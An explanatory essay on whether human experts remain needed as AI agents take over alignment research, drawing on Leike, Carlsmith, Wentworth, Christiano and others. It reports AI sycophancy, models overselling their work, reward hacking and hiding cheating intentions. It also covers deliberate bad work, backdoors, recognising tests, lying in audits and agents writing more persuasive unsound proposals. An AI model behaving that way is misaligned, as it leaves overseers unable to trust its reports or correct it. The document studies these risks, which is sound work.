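# Does human expertise matter for AI alignment research and for correcting misaligned systems?

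## What does alignment work consist of, and what is expertise in it?

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Alignment research studies how to make systems aligned and how to tell whether they are. People did all of this research for most of the field's short history, but AI developers now give a growing share of it to AI agents and plan to hand over more. These agents are language models that can write and run programs and carry out long tasks with little direction. Whether human specialists still matter, and for what, depends a good deal on what alignment research consists of.

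A shopper might ask a chatbot what two successive discounts of 15% come to and get the correct answer, 27.75%. If the shopper then objects that 15 and 15 make 30, the model may apologise and agree. Ignorance can't explain this, since the model had just given the right figure. Its developers wanted a truthful assistant and the shopper presumably wanted to know the price, and neither got what they wanted. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it is a mild kind of misalignment. Greenblatt (2026), in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes related behaviour in models that oversell their work, leave problems unmentioned and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

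A language model first learns from vast quantities of human text and picks up a fair amount about human values, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) explains. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the reward strengthens the model's tendency to agree, which developers usually also try to remove during post-training.

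To know whether they have succeeded, they need a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. For the discount problem, this might be five hundred conversations in which a user insists on a wrong answer, and the model gets a point each time it doesn't change its answer to agree. A model could get a perfect score by never agreeing to change its answer, even when the user is right. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. One fix is to add conversations in which the user is right. Another is to test the model on a held-out benchmark, which the people improving the model never see, to check whether the improvement carries over to new cases.

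### Designing methods, auditing and correcting

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did a larger version of this exercise in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out requests for personal guidance. It also used an automatic classifier to score sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes the criteria, which were whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

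Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* gives a second-hand account of Anthropic's next step. Anthropic identified which kinds of pushback triggered sycophancy, such as a flood of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios based on them. Claude answered each scenario twice, and another instance of Claude graded the answers against a description of the ideal behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other domains.

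This example involves three jobs. Finding that a quarter of the relationship conversations went wrong is auditing. Writing the scenarios and training the model on them is correction. The third job is developing the training method, in which one copy of a model grades another's answers against a written standard. Somebody had to design this method and show that it was worth using before anyone could apply it to this fault.

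An auditor often starts without knowing what is wrong. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes how agents now do part of this job. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by letting people come to harm, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Someone correcting a model starts from a known fault and has to find a change that will reduce it, which may mean finding the cause. Before releasing Opus 4.5, for instance, Anthropic found that much of the model's tendency to notice it was being tested came from one dataset, and removed that dataset. The designer of a training method has to look further ahead than either, because the method should work on faults that nobody has seen yet.

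### Cotton-Barratt's division

One can also sort the work by what it would take to automate it. Owen Cotton-Barratt does this in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress. Empirical alignment research, in his terms, means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what to aim at. Conceptual alignment research means theorising and making judgements about what to aim at, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, and he compares it to engineering, with empirical research as the science.

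An experiment on whether the two-answer procedure beats a rival is empirical research, and applying the procedure to Opus 4.7 is direct work. It is conceptual work to decide whether a model is being sycophantic when it comforts a grieving person with a half-truth. Each of the three jobs can involve more than one of these kinds of work. Auditing a particular model is mostly direct work, but deciding what the audit should count as bad behaviour is conceptual.

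Cotton-Barratt counts the design of measures as conceptual work, although researchers generally build their benchmarks while running experiments. He grants that the two are tightly intertwined in current practice, and that the measure is often the hardest part of an empirical project. He separates them because they differ in how easily they can be automated. Once a benchmark exists, an agent can try one training method after another and watch the score. Conceptual work has no comparable signal that an agent can use to check its progress. It is therefore easy to imagine agents taking over the rest of empirical research but not the design of measures. In the sycophancy case, an agent could push the 9% down towards zero under Anthropic's four criteria, but it could not learn from the falling number whether frankness towards the bereaved belonged among those criteria.

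He concludes from this, in the full text in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, that developers might be better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If so, optimising hard for the best available measure could be worse than following their best guess about how to train.

Leike is less worried about measures, and points out in *Alignment is not solved* that many areas of alignment research already have them. One is automated auditing, which is used on the models Anthropic ships. Another is performance gap recovered, which is used when a weaker teacher trains a strong model. It is the share of the gap between the teacher's score and that of a fully supervised strong model that a method closes. Where no measure exists, Leike would write a rubric, optimise against it and keep refining it until it was hard to game. He and Cotton-Barratt probably disagree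 less than this suggests. People had to do conceptual work to invent the measures Leike lists, so the remaining dispute is about how much of that work is left. Leike also calls automated auditing very imperfect, and expects that many current approaches won't work the same way once people can no longer understand what the models are doing.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a November 2024 post, Leike also distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, terms that much of this debate uses. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the distinction to alignment. A crisp task has a clear test of success that experts agree on. One example is writing the code that runs five hundred discount conversations through a model and counts how often the model gives in. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and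 reasonable experts may disagree about the result. One example is deciding whether a halved sycophancy rate in relationship advice shows that the model has become more honest. Most research tasks fall somewhere between the two.

A fuzzy task can be easy. Almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a bus, although nobody can easily write down the criteria. A mathematical proof, by contrast, may be crisp but too difficult for nearly everyone. The most worrying fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

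Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red-teaming, in which an agent attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present its findings.

They argue that alignment contains more of this than research on AI capabilities does. Someone who wants a model to be better at programming can train it, test it on programming problems and adjust the training. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model would do something harmful, but they can't responsibly test this by putting a model in a position to cause a disaster. Instead, they use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the proxies imply. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate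 alignment research?*, similarly divides research into three domains by how people evaluate results. The easiest to evaluate is "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a quantitative metric improved. The other two are normal science and conceptual research. He suspects that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than work in most other technical fields.

*Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that benchmarks like HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy tasks and so may overestimate how well agents would manage long projects.

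### What an expert knows how to do

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike agreed that one should picture AI taking over one type of task from the whole team, then another, rather than replacing employees one by one. If so, it helps to consider the different tasks in an expert's work separately.

Engineering is the most automated part of alignment work. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, could mostly run standard training and testing workflows by itself, and did most of the transcript reading, though this is a company's report about its own product. In an informal poll described in a footnote to the same post, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. That is a large share, but they would probably have accepted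 a larger cut if writing code had been most of their staff's work.

It is less clear whether researchers or models know more about past results. A model trained on the published literature knows more of it than any specialist, but much of what researchers know, especially about what failed, is in their team's notes and conversations. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on missing context and tools, and built up shared documents in response. Better record-keeping might help agents acquire this knowledge as much as better models would.

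Alignment work also involves choosing which problems to work on, a skill researchers tend to call taste. Leike concedes that his team doesn't know how to evaluate taste reliably and might struggle to automate it. His fallback is to let agents try many things and filter the findings afterwards, and he notes that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But time seems a poor measure of their importance, since an hour spent choosing the wrong problem can waste months of engineering. The tasks that aren't automated also limit the gain from automating the rest. In the AXRP interview, Leike hoped that automating 99.9% of the tasks would produce up to a thousand times as much research output, which works only if the last 0.1% doesn't grow as results accumulate.

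Choosing a measure takes a different skill. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that tasks for testing AI help with evaluation should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have some ground truth to check against. Real tasks that hard rarely have an answer key, so the designer usually has to compromise on at least one of these requirements and needs to know how that affects the result.

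The last part is judging whether a result means what it seems to mean. If sycophancy halves, the model may be franker, it may have learned to recognise the kind of scenario it trained on, or the classifier and the model may share a blind spot about what frankness is. Bowkis and colleagues assign most such judgements to people during the early stages of automation, even when agents run the experiments. The habits that Greenblatt describes make these judgements more pressing, because an agent that oversells its work will also write a persuasive report of it.

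Writing in March 2026, Africa expected agents to do nearly all well-specified technical work within six to twelve months. He expected turning a vague worry into a precise question to get perhaps twice as fast, with no larger change for eighteen months. Judgement about which directions to pursue would probably be automated last. His reasoning is that AI automates a task sooner when the results are easy to check, the specification is clear, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful and the task combines few fields. This is plausible, but it's a forecast, and he describes the quantitative evidence on turning worries into questions as thin. He also allows that judgement about directions might be a by-product of general reasoning, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly.

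### Four claims about experts

People who say alignment needs experts may be making any of four claims, and the evidence may support only some of them.

The claim that human expertise matters may mean that experts do alignment work better than agents. A contest can test this, at least where both sides accept the scoring. In August 2026, Anthropic reported one such contest on its Alignment Science Blog. It used automated alignment researchers, which are agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. The agents found post-training methods that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. If the result holds up, this version of the claim is false for that kind of task.

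They may mean that experts are needed to judge the work. Losing the contest wouldn't refute this, because someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measured the failures they were supposed to measure. Winning wouldn't establish it either, because a novice can read the score when a task is very clearly defined.

The claim that expertise matters may instead mean that experts should choose the aims, such as how blunt a model should be with someone whose marriage is failing. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still an open question what good guidance from an AI consists of. A counsellor, or the person asking, might have a better claim to expertise on that question than a machine-learning researcher.

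Finally, they may mean that the field needs many experts. This could be false even if expert judgement is indispensable, because a few dozen people might be able to supply enough of it.

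## Why hand alignment research to AI at all?

When OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, roughly a hundred people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI. By 2025 there were about six times as many, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026), but they were still a small fraction of all AI researchers. The case for automating alignment research starts from this shortage. There may be a lot of work left and little time to do it. Human researchers are few and slow, while a developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.

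Most of the remaining work concerns systems that don't exist yet. People can still read and judge what today's models produce, which is why Leike says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode". Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking" once models are far beyond human ability. Nobody knows how much research it would take to replace what breaks. If it took little, a few hundred people might manage it, and the case for automation would be much weaker.

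The matter is urgent because AI may soon do the research that makes AI more capable. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from the summer of 2026, Greenblatt expected AI research and development to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, followed by perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Five years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. These are one researcher's median guesses, and his host had long doubted them because he thought limits on computing power and on data from human experts would hold progress back. But in a July 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

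Developers can't train six hundred more alignment researchers in a few months, but they can start more agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both figures cover research of all kinds, and an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Anthropic also reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Developers in a hurry will want to cut that waiting time, and the obvious way is to have agents ask people less often.

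### The alignment MVP and Superalignment

The plan goes back to March 2022, when Leike used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment. In software, an MVP is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. An alignment MVP is an AI system that does alignment research about as well as top human experts and that people can trust to do it.

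Leike started from the idea that people can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. An alignment MVP is a more modest target. It wouldn't need internet access or a full set of human values, and it wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. His team had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by buying computing power. People wouldn't need to have fundamentally new ideas themselves, provided they could recognise good ones. This assumes that checking research is easier than doing it, which is disputed.

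Leike also saw a serious drawback. Most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes to ordinary machine-learning work, so a system that could do it might speed up AI capabilities even more. He answered that companies would automate machine-learning research anyway, so building an alignment MVP wouldn't much affect the overall pace.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this a company programme. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, would lead a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The team would use AI to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge, search automatically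 for bad behaviour and problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Leike took the same goal to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that his team only has to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself, rather than align superintelligence directly. He thinks this is feasible because a human-level model would be working in the team's own field, so its members could follow the work. He also reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses.

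### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith developed the idea most fully in his April 2025 essay, which compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could build an alignment MVP and finish the research with its help.

Carlsmith argues that the second route can't be harder than the first, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too. People who can't align a superintelligence unaided may still be able to build an MVP and use it to align one. This is why he makes the level of top human experts his milestone. A developer whose AI reaches that level can do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster, without yet having to control or understand anything superhuman.

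The argument shows that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but not that it is much easier. Carlsmith believes it is much easier, since superintelligence should bring problems of its own, but he concedes that one could think nearly all the difficulty lies in building a trustworthy human-level researcher. A system that only matched the best human researchers would also offer speed rather than deeper insight.

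Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good. Before then, agents could keep working while people evaluated their earlier work and stepped in only when they found a problem. It's not obvious how long this arrangement would last. If the human checks matter, research can't safely get far ahead of them, but if agents don't wait for the checks, the arrangement begins to look like hand-off. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the same dilemma to 80,000 Hours in February 2026, saying that checking everything slows the work down and not checking gives the AIs the power to take over.

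Carlsmith would automate empirical research first, because experiments make it easier to tell good work from bad. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid its intentions. Such work resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of reaching agreement. In some ways it's easier than those fields, since researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run their experiments at computer speed. People can't test conceptual research this way, so they have to judge it by argument, as in philosophy, where disagreements have often lasted for centuries.

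He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an alignment MVP mostly with empirical research, much as one could build an AI physicist without first making much progress in physics. He assumes that aligning superintelligence will also need a lot of conceptual work, so the MVP has to be able to do both kinds of research.

Automated experimenters could help by testing the methods people would use to judge conceptual work. They might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. They might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers who had missed them could catch them with AI assistance. Or they might train a model on easier physics problems and test it on harder ones. If it did well, that would be some evidence that its answers could be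 trusted on even harder problems, where nobody could check them.

The fields most like conceptual alignment research have the fewest known answers to test AI against. Carlsmith replies that philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a forceful objection, even when they disagree on the big questions, so researchers can at least test AI on narrower ones. Anthropic has since acted on a version of this idea. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that his team had assigned its automated researchers to scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. He said that most alignment research takes research taste to evaluate, and that progress on oversight would let the agents work on fuzzier problems. But three months earlier he had reported that his team had made little progress in its oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on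 them for much of 2025. The step from empirical to conceptual research is therefore the least proven part of the plan.

Carlsmith lists many ways that automating alignment research could fail. Perhaps no amount of research at the level of top humans is enough. Or it might be enough, but developers build an alignment MVP and then don't give it the time or computing power. They might also never get one, even though their models have the ability, because nobody can tell good output from output that flatters the evaluator or games the test. Carlsmith also points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and that automating any task takes a lot of dull engineering that someone has to do. A misaligned AI could also do bad work on purpose, which would call for much stricter checking than honest mistakes do.

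He still thinks there is "a real shot", partly because he doesn't want to rely on the alternatives. The problem might be easy, or powerful AI might take decades to arrive, but nobody can make either happen. Governments might impose a long global pause, or scientists might learn to emulate human brains on computers to get fast human researchers. He'd support serious work on both, but expects a pause to be very hard to achieve and brain emulation to need a slowdown too.

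### Each generation aligns the next

A human-level AI researcher would only be the start. In a scheme called bootstrapping, each generation of AI helps to align a slightly more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues describe how people and many copies of Agent N would work out how to align Agent N+1. They would then do an overall safety assessment, using all the evidence to make a calibrated estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be dangerously misaligned. If the estimate is low enough, Agent N+1 helps to align its successor, and people do a smaller share of the research each time.

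This works only if the first agent is trustworthy and each step is small enough for the current agent to handle. The risk of failure also grows with each step. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, the chance of preserving it through ten steps would be about 60%. The real odds might be better, because a later agent might notice and repair an earlier mistake, or worse, because an agent with a blind spot could pass it on.

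Cotra finds AI labour built into the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several individual researchers have written similar plans, including Sam Bowman, who manages safety work at Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. Hobbhahn also co-wrote *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* with Pistillo and others, which warns that each generation could inherit the misalignment of the last while becoming more capable. This is consistent with his own plan, because the paper's objection is that companies are delegating more and more before anyone can guarantee that the agents they start with are aligned. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although people still set the broad direction and decided what to release.

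Greenblatt takes a similar position in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026. He expects companies to find it increasingly uncompetitive not to defer to AI, and thinks it safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Two months later, the magazine *Transformer* concluded that current models "absolutely are not" trustworthy enough to align their successors. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told the magazine that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about how a more capable system will behave when it works independently.

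Copying a model also has a drawback that advocates of automation tend to leave out. In a comment beneath *Alignment is not solved*, the researcher Jacob Pfau argued that people can trust science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so 30,000 agents are much less useful for catching errors than 30,000 independent researchers. A developer could mix models from different companies, but models trained on similar text with similar methods probably share some blind spots too.

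### Will developers use AI labour for safety?

Even if bootstrapping could work, companies may not do enough of it. They already put most of their human researchers on making AI more capable, and there is no obvious reason they would use human-level AIs differently. A company in the lead will probably have a rival a few months behind, so it can still argue, as it does now, that it must keep advancing to stay competitive.

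OpenAI's record supports this doubt. Half a dozen people familiar with the company's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one case, at one company, involving a team of people. A shortfall would matter more with automated researchers, because a safety team's computing power would also determine how many researchers it has.

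One reply is that companies may change their priorities once the danger is plain, though a company that meant to do so could make the promise more believable by moving some staff and computing power to alignment now. A better reply is that a constant share might be enough. If a company gives 5% of its effort to alignment today and 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce will grow as fast as its capabilities workforce. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power, so a shortage of chips might hold back capabilities research more. He notes that this could change if researchers had to repeat the initial training of large models, which takes a lot of computing power, to find out what makes them misaligned. Whether 5% would be enough depends on how fast alignment gets harder as capabilities grow, which nobody has measured.

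Capabilities research may also be easier to automate, because its feedback is clearer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called AI research and development "pretty verifiable". A company can have an agent train a small model on eight chips, reward the agent when the model learns faster, and repeat this with thousands of variations. The agent can tell when it is halfway to its target, and the gains from separate improvements usually add together.

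Carlsmith answers that reward hacking and sycophancy also hinder capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them. He admits that this is only partly reassuring. A company can retry a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it accepts a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe. Some alignment work does have clear feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents reduced ten known faults that they could measure. Automated alignment research is therefore most likely to fall behind on conceptual questions, where thousands of agents could produce arguments that a system is safe much faster than anyone could work out which to believe.

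## Does judging alignment research take the same expertise as doing it?

Leike's plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research even when they couldn't have produced it. If they can, a small team can pick out the best of what thousands of agents write.

John Wentworth (2023), an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that what people can get from an expert depends mainly on how well they understand the subject themselves, and that making the AI a better expert does little to remove this limit.

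### The ignorant client

Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an engineer for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. When the engineer explains that nobody can draw this, the client takes him to mean that it's possible in principle. People delegating alignment research likewise wouldn't know what to ask for, or whether their request made sense. An honest expert might misread what they wanted, and a dishonest one could give them something that only looked right.

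The client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth made this point in his 2020 essay *What Money Cannot Buy*. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English dairy farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid almost any price for that knowledge, but many healers claimed to have a remedy and he couldn't tell which was right. When the expert is an AI, developers make this choice during training, and raters who can't tell expert alignment work from confident nonsense will reward both.

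Wentworth's main example is a user who asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. GPT-3 only predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model confirms that it is doing this, and their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so they can trust the answer. They have checked for deception without noticing that the answer has nothing to do with the plan's actual consequences. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, but he thinks the real ones will be subtler. Trial and error won't help, because people can't fix a failure they haven't noticed.

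Better tools might help non-experts judge alignment research. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane on which the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots who had just landed kept retracting the gear by accident. The fix was a little rubber wheel on the gear lever. He objects that designing such a tool still takes an expert, because the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent. That's true, but one expert's tool can serve many non-experts, so this part of his argument doesn't show that every reviewer has to be an expert.

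He still thinks partial understanding helps. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the GPT-3 mistake. In a June 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gave outsourcing most alignment work a significant chance of success, though he didn't expect it to usually work. He advises people who hope to outsource the problem to first learn as much as they can about aligning systems much smarter than themselves.

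### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, give the usual reply that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Leike (2022) gives many examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone can tell, slow to find. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build.

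He also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee is right. The reviewers also write such papers themselves, so this evidence suggests that experts can check research in much less time than it takes to do it, but not that people with less expertise could check it.

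The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Christiano and Leike mostly want to know whether checking research takes less labour than doing it, while Wentworth wants to know how much the checker has to understand. If a specialist can judge in a day work that would have taken her a year to write, checking saves a lot of labour but still requires her expertise.

Judging work can be easier than doing it and still take a lot of expertise, as encryption shows. In the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Christiano thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Another commenter replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning to recognise a good cipher, mainly by discovering the attacks it would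 have to withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. Judging one more cipher may take little effort, but only because cryptographers spent decades learning how, and alignment researchers haven't had that long.

Christiano placed alignment "somewhere in the middle" between fields like mathematics, where recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one, and fields where everything rests on complicated judgement. Wentworth answered that checking is easy only where researchers have robust definitions of what they are looking for, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano replied that people can recognise a robust definition more easily than they can invent one. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone check alignment work before somebody has found the definitions.

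Christiano and Leike also argue that if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, a person who solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone else, so research without AI faces the same problem. This argument doesn't depend on how easy checking is, and it is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI-produced research merely because people can't check it perfectly. But it doesn't show that human and AI-produced research are equally hard to judge. Wentworth pointed out that a human author knows how she reached her conclusion and can use that as evidence, and an audience can learn to follow her reasoning. An AI may think so differently that inventing a human-sounding chain of reasoning would be easier for it than following one.

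In the 2024 post, Wentworth applied his view to shopping. He says that when he looks closely at almost any object in his house, he finds that it is worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Several commenters objected that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy. One wrote that he could tell whether a bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Some also said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's views. The commenters have a point about bottles, since a buyer saves a lot of work even if he misses a few faults. But a developer deciding whether to trust a powerful system needs to know how often the check fails, and can't learn that from the fact that checking takes less work than the research.

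### A proof, a patch and a hidden aim

The expertise needed to check an AI's work depends a lot on what the AI produces. A mathematical proof is about the best case. Clark relays a startup's account of an AI system that produced a complete proof of a conjecture in quantum computing. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Someone who knows nothing about quantum computing can rely on the proof's logic if they trust Lean.

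Someone who checks a proof with Lean can't tell from the result whether the proved statement means what they hope it means. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Every step might follow, but he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the premises describe them correctly. A proof that a model is honest would have the same weakness. Lean can't check whether the formal definition captures honesty, so a person would have to judge that.

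A software patch is harder to judge. If a program crashes on a particular input, anyone who can run it can install the patch, try the input again and see whether the program still crashes. But this test can't rule out that the patch has opened a security hole somewhere else. To check for that, a programmer has to read the code, which is often faster than writing it.

Checking the patch takes some expertise if its author is careless, but a good deal more if the author may be malicious. Leike concedes that reviewers may not dare to run code from an AI they distrust. Rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also mentions that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack could read every line of the training code and miss it.

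A claim that a model has no hidden aims is the hardest of the three to check. An agent that finds a hidden aim can give people a prompt that exposes it for them to try, but it has no similar evidence to show when it finds nothing. The model may have no hidden aims, but it's also possible that the search was poor, the model recognised the test and behaved well, or the agent lied. To tell which explanation is right, a reviewer has to think of places where the agent didn't look, which takes about as much expertise as planning the search.

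Wentworth's strongest point is that if people's survival depends on a system having a property they can't check, being able to check a hundred others won't make it safe to outsource alignment research. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is deceptive and whether its notion of a human being carries over to new situations. One commenter replied that people can detect some forms of deception, and that if a training process keeps producing those forms, developers can stop using it or study why. This would lower the risk, but developers still wouldn't know how much deception they had missed, and the commenter thought selecting training processes this way had a pretty low chance of working.

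### What happens when bad work gets more persuasive

Suppose agents submit 100 alignment proposals, of which 20 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones will accept 18 sound and 8 unsound. About 69% of the proposals she accepts are sound, compared with 20% of those submitted. If she accepted 40% of the unsound proposals instead, she would accept 18 sound and 32 unsound, and only 36% of the accepted proposals would be sound.

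This can happen without her becoming a worse reviewer, because the agents may have learned to write more convincingly. The table shows how her results change if the unsound proposals become more persuasive while the number of sound proposals and her ability to recognise them stay the same.

| Share of unsound proposals accepted | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound |
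|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 20% | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 40% | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |

By the last row, she does no better than if she accepted proposals at random. Her employer may not notice, because accepted proposals have risen from 26 to 90, which makes the research programme look more than three times as productive.

Training can cause this. In the 2022 thread, Wentworth argued that developers who reward proposals for looking good to a reviewer also reward fooling the reviewer. He added that far more documents look like good alignment proposals than are good ones, so an AI that searches for proposals that look good will rarely find one that is good. Christiano answered that this counting argument would apply equally to human authors, and thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic people. He agreed that fooling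 a hurried reviewer is easier than doing good work, but expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer fairly quickly if the reviewer took longer and heard from well-informed critics. The counting argument seems too strong, since it would also imply that nearly all human research is bad. But Christiano's answer depends on long reviews and informed critics, and a developer in a hurry may not provide either.

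A reviewer can also be stricter. Leike noted that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because developers can always pay for more proposals. If the reviewer accepted only half of the sound work and 2% of the unsound work, about 86% of what she accepted would be sound. She would reject ten good proposals, but the agents could soon write more. Adding a second reviewer could also help. If both reviewers are like the one in the table's first row and proposals have to pass both, the share rises to 95%, provided their mistakes are independent. If they tend to fall for the same arguments, the second adds little. Strictness also adds little when a reviewer can't see what is wrong with a proposal, because she can then only be stricter by rejecting good and bad work alike.

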